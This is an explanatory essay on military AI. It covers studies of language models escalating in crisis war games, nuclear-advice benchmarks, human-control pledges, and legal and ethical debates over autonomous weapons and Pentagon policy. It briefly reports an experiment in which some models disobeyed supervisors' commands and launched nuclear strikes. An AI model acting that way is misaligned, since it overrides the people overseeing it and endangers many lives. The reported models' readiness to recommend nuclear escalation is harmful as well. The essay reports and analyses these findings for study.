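*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and language models played a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 human players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. They formed 48 teams, which advised the US president in two rounds and chose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by writing out a discussion among imaginary team members and then choosing actions.

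GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts less closely. Not all the differences favoured escalation. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting a new AI weapon do the targeting.

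GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. None of the models behaved measurably differently when the researchers described the team members as strict pacifists rather than "aggressive sociopaths". A planner could hardly use such models to predict how a particular foreign leader would behave.

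Even expert teams that had chosen de-escalation in the first round acted aggressively 65% of the time in the second round, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. The gap between the experts and GPT-4 is within the margin of error.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a harder game, a confrontation between two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assesses its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do and then secretly chooses an action, which may be different. The 30 options range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves also have a small chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent never learns that this was an accident.

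GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. By Payne's count, 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% reached threats of strategic strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of these GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear move, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

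GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with a deadline. In games without a fixed end, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then on the last turn ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then escalated the strikes to all-out war. Tests using only open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look like the safest of the three models. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as the possible fall of a government, which may explain part of the change.

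The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used tactical weapons. It seems to include every game that reached the tactical level or higher on Payne's ladder, which ranks threats of strategic attack above the actual use of tactical weapons, so some of those games may have contained only threats. The rules also reward escalation. Territory goes to whichever side acts more forcefully each turn, and a large enough lead wins the game, so making concessions is usually bad play. The result is still worrying, because a real government could also describe a crisis to its AI adviser as something to win before a deadline.

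### One model, three very different results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed the competition and asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested an extreme case in which the model advises a country that can destroy a defenceless opponent with no risk of retaliation. The prompt adds that the country's leaders expect to win. All three studies included GPT-5.2.

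| Study | What nuclear use gains in the game | How often GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|---:|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing specified | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Territory, but the enemy can retaliate | 17% of games* |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, and perhaps escape from defeat | 100% of games* |
| Touchent | Certain victory | 93–100% of runs |

*May include games with threats only.

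One model therefore ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them. A rate of nuclear use from a single game reflects the game at least as much as the model.

Much smaller changes can matter too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. A seemingly harmless instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93%. The language made little difference to five of the nine models, which launched in most runs anyway.

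The models in Jensen and colleagues' study recommended threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and recommended using it far less often. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. This difference may reflect the two countries' different strategies rather than bias. The models' inconsistency is harder to justify. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asks only once can't tell whether the model would answer differently the next time.

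These games have no real stakes, which is also a weakness of war games with human players. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play their scenarios for comparison, and AI companies have since released newer models. The games are good evidence that models can give dangerous advice, but not that leaders would follow it. The most useful experiment would give some officials a model's advice during a simulated crisis, give others none, and compare their decisions. No such trial seems to be public.

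### Telling a model to calm down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to make a model more cautious without retraining it. They had Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, play a version of Rivera and colleagues' game. When they told it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and the number of nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to zero. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%, while giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

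That is a large effect for fewer than 50 extra words. Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too thin to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in a scenario with no initial conflict, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. GPT-5.2 was also restrained until it faced a deadline. Less randomness makes advice more consistent, but not necessarily more cautious. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

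Orders may not prevent escalation either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### How a crisis could get out of hand

The games mostly test how biased advice could lead to escalation, which is only one route. If the model recommends threats too readily, automation bias may sway a leader who hasn't decided what to do. A model can do as much harm by omitting options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated lists of options that leave out more creative solutions.

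Even balanced advice could be dangerous if it leaves leaders less time to decide. Suppose one country uses AI to find another's missile launchers and plan an attack on them in ten minutes instead of two hours. The other country may fear losing its missiles before it can use them, and so keep them ready to launch at short notice. A false alarm is then more likely to lead to a real launch.

Third, automated systems on both sides can escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. Trading programs interacted in a similar way in the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. According to the US regulators' report, a fund's program was selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures, and it sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell still faster. At its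 lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Prices began to recover after an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the fund's sale caused.

Two armies could get into a similar loop if one side's software moved missiles in response to the other's patrols, and the other side's software then sent more patrols. Unlike traders, the armies have no exchange that can halt both sides. Each army could still build a pause into its own system, and the Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

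### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. US-Soviet relations were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

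Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that he had not expected the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars also showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. He had no authority to launch anything. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have decided to launch on the evidence of a single system, without confirmation from radars and other sources. That may well have been the rule, but Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack at the time and would have had only minutes to decide. Nobody can know how they would have reacted to a report of five incoming missiles. Much of the detail comes from interviews that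 Petrov gave years later.

A simple calculation supports both his doubts and the rule about confirmation. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false satellite alarm is 1 in 1,000. If the satellites never miss a real attack, an alarm has about a 9% chance of being genuine. If an equally reliable radar then reports missiles too, the chance rises to 99%, provided the radar's errors are independent of the satellites'. If one AI program interprets both signals and makes the same mistake in each, the second report adds no information and the chance is still 9%.

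### AI in warning, planning and command

Nuclear forces already use a lot of automation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American systems detect and track possible launches with semi-automated technology, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. In planning, AI could match weapons to targets and draft the options a president chooses from. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts which parts will fail. AI could also help keep communications working after an attack. The most dangerous use would be letting AI issue or carry out a launch order.

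There is a good case for using AI in warning. A modern program could have compared the flashes of 1983 with the positions of the sun and clouds, and shown Petrov that they were probably reflections. AI could also give leaders more time. If a missile will land in 15 minutes, cutting the staff's assessment of the warning from eight minutes to three leaves a president 12 minutes to decide instead of seven. The same tools might match a rival's troop movements to last year's exercise, or suggest a diplomatic offer that exhausted advisers had overlooked.

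Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, which weakens this case. Engineers would have to train and test the software on missile tests and simulations, and a real attack or an unusual false alarm might look different from both. Commanders could also use the extra five minutes to launch earlier instead of thinking longer. The safest use is probably the one that would have helped Petrov, in which the software looks for reasons to doubt an alarm and cannot raise one by itself.

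### Promises about nuclear decisions

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects what governments have promised.

- **United States, Britain and France:** In August 2022 they jointly committed themselves to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026, and France cited the joint commitment in its own 2026 report. Britain has separately promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.
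- **China:** In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A Chinese white paper a year later said that humans must bear the ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control.

Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, so of the nine countries with nuclear weapons only Israel and North Korea have not.

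The US defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for positive human actions in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In 2023, members of both parties introduced a stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have written the Pentagon's human-in-the-loop policy into law, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*, but it does not seem to have passed.

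The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision and the American law covers its execution, so an AI model could write the whole briefing without breaching either. The joint commitment of 2022 goes further by including "informing" the decision, but it does not specify what the human must do. Suppose a model drafts five options, four of them nuclear strikes, for a president who has ten minutes. An aide glances at the list and passes it on, and the president picks one. Humans are involved at each stage, but nobody asks which options the model left out.

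Governments are not close to settling such questions. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Perry World House nevertheless thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other arms control agreements.

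A government can also act alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems for the new risks. Such a review could require that two sensors with separate software confirm any attack, and that briefings for leaders identify which parts a model wrote. It could also require staff to ask the model a crisis question several times, in different words, and tell the president if the answers differ.

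## Is it lawful or right to let a machine decide to kill?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers every attack, including the drone attacks and air strikes that the promises about human control of nuclear weapons leave out. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that selects its own targets can comply with this law. Some philosophers think it would be wrong to let a machine kill people even if it could do so lawfully.

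### A drone near a market

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy missile trucks. The drone finds a truck beside a busy market, and its software labels the truck "military" with 95% confidence. An attack would have to satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not aimed at a specific military objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling in a wood and fires blindly into the trees. She probably breaks the rule, unless she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood, in which case she probably doesn't.

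The drone's 95% also depends on how many of the vehicles around it are military. If the figure is accurate in tests where half the vehicles are military, but only one in 50 near this market is, the chance that a "military" label is right falls to about 28%. The law does not specify what percentage would be enough. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Some doubt almost always remains, and lawyers disagree about how much is acceptable.

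Correctly identifying an object may not be enough to establish whether attacking it is lawful. An army ambulance is a military vehicle, but the law protects it. A baker's van becomes a lawful target if soldiers use it to carry ammunition, even though it looks the same. The ICRC (2026) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and to ban those that target people directly. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded, and the ICRC considers it extremely hard for a machine to recognise them.

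Proportionality matters even if the truck certainly carries a missile. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The harm is fairly easy to estimate. If 12 civilians are within range of the blast and each has a 25% chance of dying, the attack would kill three of them on average. But no formula gives the number of civilian deaths that destroying a missile truck would justify. Destroying a launcher about to fire at a city is worth more than destroying an empty one, and reasonable commanders may disagree about how much more.

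A program can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage only if someone has already specified how many deaths a given advantage would justify. Yuval Abraham's sources said that early in the Gaza war, Israeli officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli military said its procedures require an individual assessment of each target, which the proportionality rule also requires.

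An attacker must also take precautions, doing everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. If the drone waits five minutes for the truck to leave the market, the expected deaths might drop from three to 0.2, but with a 10% chance of losing the truck. Software could estimate these figures too, perhaps faster than a person, but lawyers could still dispute whether the army has to accept the 10% risk. Buchan thinks commanders can often judge best what is feasible, because they know the battlefield. But if jamming has cut the drone's link, its commander doesn't know what is happening at the market. The commander then has to take precautions before launch, for example by excluding the market from the search area until it closes.

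Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the law treats each attack as the result of a single decision, which does not fit a swarm of drones that jointly select targets. The lawyer Valentin Jeutner thinks comprehensive rules already govern autonomous weapons, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Jeutner is right that the market strike is unlawful without a new treaty. But the existing rules give a commander little guidance on how large an area, or how many hours of searching, one decision to launch may cover.

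### Approving a weapon whose software changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon, and a state that buys one must do its own review. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but according to Buchan fewer than 20 countries are known to review weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined but still review weapons, the United States as a matter of policy. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can't tell how thorough they are.

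Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that is good at telling fighters from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist of when to use it.

Such conditions require a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the market drone's software mislabels fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers would have to see it label about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. Those vehicles would also have to resemble the ones in the war. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system performs well, its good results may be "more luck than judgement".

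The results also apply only to the version that the testers used. Suppose engineers update the software to find more launchers. The update raises the share of military vehicles that the software detects from 90% to 95%, but also raises its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. In a place where 1% of vehicles are military, the share of "military" labels that are correct would fall from 90% to 66%.

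It is unclear whether such an update requires a new review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but changing software that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack an enemy's networks would. The update above doesn't change the drone's function, but it makes the drone more dangerous to civilians, so it should probably count as material. An army could rerun the same tests after every update and have lawyers review the weapon again whenever the error rate passes an agreed limit.

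Buying the software from a company makes legal review harder. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) compares buying military AI to buying a service, because suppliers keep changing the software. The supplier may also hold much of the performance data, which contracts or trade secrets can prevent it from sharing. A weapon that continues to learn after delivery is even harder to review, because nobody may have tested the version that attacks someone.

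### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He observes that soldiers often break the law because they are frightened, angry or vengeful. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot has no such feelings and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire for longer. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks any attack that would violate the rules stored in it. He concludes that armies should use robots with this program if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, but he has also supported a moratorium until someone shows that they would.

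However, emotions cause only some of the harm. Much of it comes from misidentification, as in Afghanistan, and a machine without emotions that mistakes a baker's truck for a launcher will still destroy it. Removing fear and anger also removes compassion. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, argues that decisions about force need human emotion as well as analysis. For example, a soldier may refuse to shoot a boy carrying ammunition even when the law might permit it.

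An army can also switch the governor off or give it different rules. The ICRC points out that armies could in theory use anti-personnel mines lawfully but overwhelmingly have not. Arkin's argument is strongest where soldiers make mistakes because they are in danger. At a checkpoint, a soldier may have three seconds to decide whether a car that fails to stop contains a bomb. A robot could let the car come closer, because the army would lose only a robot if the car exploded.

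### Does a machine's victim lose their dignity?

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro think that nobody may kill a person without first considering whether that person should die. They think only a human can do this, because only humans understand what a life is worth. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, no human considers whether the victim should die. They conclude that such a weapon would violate the victim's dignity even if it never made a mistake. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise objects to reducing people to "data points".

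But a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it either. Heyns and Asaro could answer that the gunner at least decides to attack the people in that trench at that moment. A commander who sends a drone to the same trench for two minutes has arguably made the same decision, while one who sends it to search a whole district for a day has not. The dignity argument therefore depends heavily on how widely and how long the weapon searches.

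A harder objection is that most people would rather survive than have a human decide to kill them. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, banning them for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of a ban can accept those deaths, much as many people reject torture even when it might save someone.

Some lawyers think the dignity argument has a legal basis in the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. Buchan thinks states have not treated the clause as a separate standard for weapons, and that it only helps interpret other rules. If so, current law does not ban these weapons on grounds of dignity, and the argument is instead a reason to make new law.

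### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has recognised that they are surrendering, and perhaps calculated that guarding them would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that in this case it would be unfair to blame anyone:

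1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes. Otherwise the army treats its enemies like vermin.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learned to act in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target and the commander's orders did not determine its choice.
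4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers can act on their own but are too young to bear full responsibility, and their commanders do not fully control them.

The claim about the commander is the easiest to attack. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they didn't choose which child. Sparrow accepts similar reasoning for existing autonomous weapons, which he compares to artillery whose shells may miss their target. His argument is about future machines that act on something like their own reasons, so it does not rule out the market drone.

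Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for an autonomous weapon's actions. This would partly answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since the person would have agreed to be held responsible. But a junior officer whose superiors order him to sign has not agreed freely, and courts would be unlikely to imprison a minister for an attack he or she neither ordered nor foresaw.

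One can also doubt that every death in war needs someone to blame, since soldiers sometimes kill people in accidents that are nobody's fault. Sparrow allows for such accidents, but rejects any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

### If war costs the attacker less

Fear of losing soldiers discourages governments from going to war. Sparrow notes that armed forces wanted uncrewed aircraft partly to avoid politically unacceptable casualties. If machines do the fighting, governments may start more wars or continue them for longer, and more people may die on the other side. Schwarz and Dorsey warn of autonomous warfare making violence "easier to unleash and harder to control".

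The argument that autonomous weapons make war more likely by protecting soldiers would also count against body armour and remotely piloted drones. Autonomy mainly adds scale, because an army no longer needs a pilot for every drone. A small country could use that scale to deter an invasion, which would make war less likely. And if autonomous weapons cut the deaths in each war by 40%, total deaths would rise only if the number of wars rose by more than two-thirds. Nobody has good estimates of how these weapons would affect the number of wars or the deaths in each one, so the argument is a reason for caution but a weak reason for a ban.

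### Which arguments apply to advisory software?

Geairon (2026) observes in *Deciding under algorithms* that military AI is now used mostly for planning and targeting, before anyone uses force. Most arguments about autonomous weapons apply to that software in a weaker or different form.

| Issue | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on attacks | People must apply them largely before launch | People can apply them to each target, but may rely on the software's facts |
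| Article 36 review | Required of states in the treaty | Disputed |
| Responsibility gap | Serious if the machine acts on its own reasons | Arises if the user cannot check the advice |
| Dignity | Applies when the weapon targets people | Applies if approval is only a formality |
| Better compliance | The machine must judge the situation itself | Software can warn a person, who then decides |
| Easier war | Fewer soldiers at risk and fewer pilots | Faster targeting with fewer staff |

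Buchan argues that software counts as a means of warfare, and so needs a legal review, if it directly affects an army's ability to attack. The Gospel and Lavender would therefore need a review even though people make the final decisions, while navigation software would not. The same reasoning seems to cover the Maven Smart System. However, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its policy may not require a review of Maven.

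Sparrow saw that a responsibility gap could arise even when a person makes the final decision. He described a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft because an AI system has marked it as hostile. If the mark is wrong and the pilot had no way to check it, blaming the pilot seems unfair. The dignity argument applies fairly well to Lavender if officers did spend only 20 seconds on each name, because that is hardly enough time to consider whether someone should die.

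Advisory software can also give an army much of the benefit that Arkin hopes for while people still choose the targets. The ICRC accepts that such software could search public sources for civilians near a target, or recommend the weapon that would harm the fewest of them.

### Who is responsible when nobody meant to kill civilians?

Suppose the drone attacks the truck by the market. The truck turns out to belong to a baker, and four people die.

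A war crime requires someone to have acted wilfully. *War torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that this means intent or recklessness, depending on the crime. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a careless one may not have noticed it. The International Criminal Court's statute is generally stricter and requires intent and knowledge. An operator who followed instructions and had no reason to doubt the drone has therefore committed no war crime.

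The commander's liability depends on what he or she knew. A commander who had seen tests in which the software often mislabelled delivery trucks, and who launched the drone towards a market anyway, may have been reckless. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains why that doctrine is hard to apply to robots: there has to be a crime to prevent or punish, and a machine without intentions cannot commit one.

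Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the July 2026 deaths in Zaporizhzhia to argue that the requirement of intent leaves a gap, because the drone's operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That case is a poor example. If the petrol station had no military use, deliberately sending a drone to attack it could be a war crime whichever tank the software picked. The market drone is a better example, because its commander wanted to hit a missile truck.

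Developers are even less likely to face punishment. An engineer who hid a known fault might be guilty of a crime, but one who made an honest mistake would not be. Suing the company would also be difficult. In the United States, according to Crootof, military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects.

That leaves the state, which is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. GIGA, a German research institute, therefore goes too far when it maintains that humanitarian law cannot assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts because no single actor understands or controls the system well enough. But the state is responsible only if the law was violated. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the mistake was reasonable, the attack on the baker's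 truck was lawful, and the state owes the families nothing.

### Paying for accidents

Crootof considers the high bar for war crimes appropriate and does not think courts should imprison people for accidents. She instead proposes making states pay for the harm through "war torts". In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and a careless driver may owe money without having committed a crime. Crootof first proposed war torts for autonomous weapons, and her later article *War Torts* extends the idea to armed conflict in general, with states paying for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts.

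Families would then not have to prove what a commander was thinking. The lack of direct evidence about what American commanders knew before the Minab strike is a serious obstacle to a criminal trial, but it would matter much less to a claim for compensation. The claim would also not depend on whether AI had chosen the target, advised on it or played no part.

The main difficulty is getting states to agree to pay for the harm caused by attacks that the law permits. They do sometimes create special bodies to handle claims from particular wars, such as the proposed International Claims Commission for Ukraine. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) objects that these bodies help only victims who have enough political support, and favours a general system.

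A rich state might also treat compensation as a fee for careless bombing, so the amount matters. Suppose accidents kill 50 civilians a year and the state pays $100,000 for each death. If a $3 million improvement to its targeting software prevented half of those deaths, the state would save only $2.5 million in compensation. At $200,000 per death, the state would save $5 million, so even an army that cared only about money would have a reason to buy the improvement.

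## Who sets the limits inside a country?

A country's defence ministry, legislature and courts can limit how its armed forces use AI before a strike goes wrong, and so can the companies that supply the software. In 2026, the US Pentagon excluded the AI company Anthropic from its work after the company refused to drop two restrictions on the military's use of its models. Two courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

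### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It determines which weapons need a "senior review" on top of the usual procurement steps. It doesn't ban any type of weapon, though many people think it does, according to Lawfare. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots.

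The drone that searches for any missile truck within ten kilometres of the depot selects its own targets, so it counts as autonomous and needs the review twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition instead of the under secretary for research and engineering.

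In the first review, the officials mostly check designs and plans. The drone must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". It must finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, the developers need results from tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool the drone. They must also show that trained operators can understand the controls and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

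The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for testing that matches the consequences of a mistaken attack, which leaves the three officials to decide how many civilian trucks the drone may mislabel. It also says that minimising failures doesn't mean never attacking.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects
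- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against objects

The first exemption is the widest. The same drone with the same vision software may need no senior review if an operator has to mark each truck on live video, because the drone's category depends on how the military intends to use it. Someone has to document the decision to exempt a weapon, and can ask a Pentagon working group for advice. Commanders need approval before they later switch the drone to searching by itself. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets also requires a new review, which partly solves the problem of software updates, though people may disagree about what is substantial.

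The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". During a war, almost any useful weapon could fit that description. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's rules on testing and human judgment. Human Rights Watch criticised the directive's 2023 version for keeping these waivers and leaving important terms ambiguous.

Outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed to undergo it, and in 2023 it was still unclear whether any had. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no official statement that the country hadn't. Some projects could eventually qualify, such as Project Whiplash, which is developing autonomous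 armed jet skis.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but the 2023 text is apparently still in force, unless the Pentagon has issued a revision without publishing it.

The memorandum calls for weapons policy to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which could mean stricter or looser rules. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a revised policy sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego 2026). The commentator in Just Security would prefer a modest update that clarifies how specific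 a "specific target group" must be and where AI agents that help plan attacks fit in the policy.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further by proposing to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. That would probably bring parts of the Maven Smart System under the directive. Three senior officials could reasonably review the functions that nominate and rank targets, and review them again when the ranking method changes. Reviewing all of Maven after every change would be impractical, since much of it handles logistics and budgets.

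### Which rules cover databases and target lists?

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It is meant to keep weapons from attacking targets their operators did not intend, and a database cannot attack anything. The limit is also practical, because many users of an intelligence database never plan a strike. Oddly, though, three senior officials have to approve the drone that searches for missile trucks, while none of them has to approve the software that labels a food warehouse a missile depot, even if a bomber crew then attacks the warehouse.

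Other rules do apply to such software. The law of armed conflict covers any attack that relies on it, and the intelligence directives on sourcing and accountability cover the analysis behind it. The five AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 require, among other things, that staff understand how their AI systems work and test them for as long as they are in use. The principles are broad enough to cover a ranking program, but they do not name an official who must approve it or a test it must pass.

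The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* covers the cybersecurity of national security systems. Good security can keep an intruder from changing the depot's record, but it won't detect that the army moved out three years ago.

NSPM-11 cancelled the Biden-era minimum rules for risky uses of AI. It gave officials 90 days to issue a replacement policy for national security systems and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It is not publicly clear whether these are finished. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

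### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Hegseth had set the direction in an AI strategy of 9 January 2026. It calls for an "AI-first" military and starts seven priority projects, including one on drone swarms and one on AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. It aims to give the military new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a board that can waive many of the Pentagon's own requirements. The strategy accepts the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want, on the grounds that moving too slowly is a greater risk.

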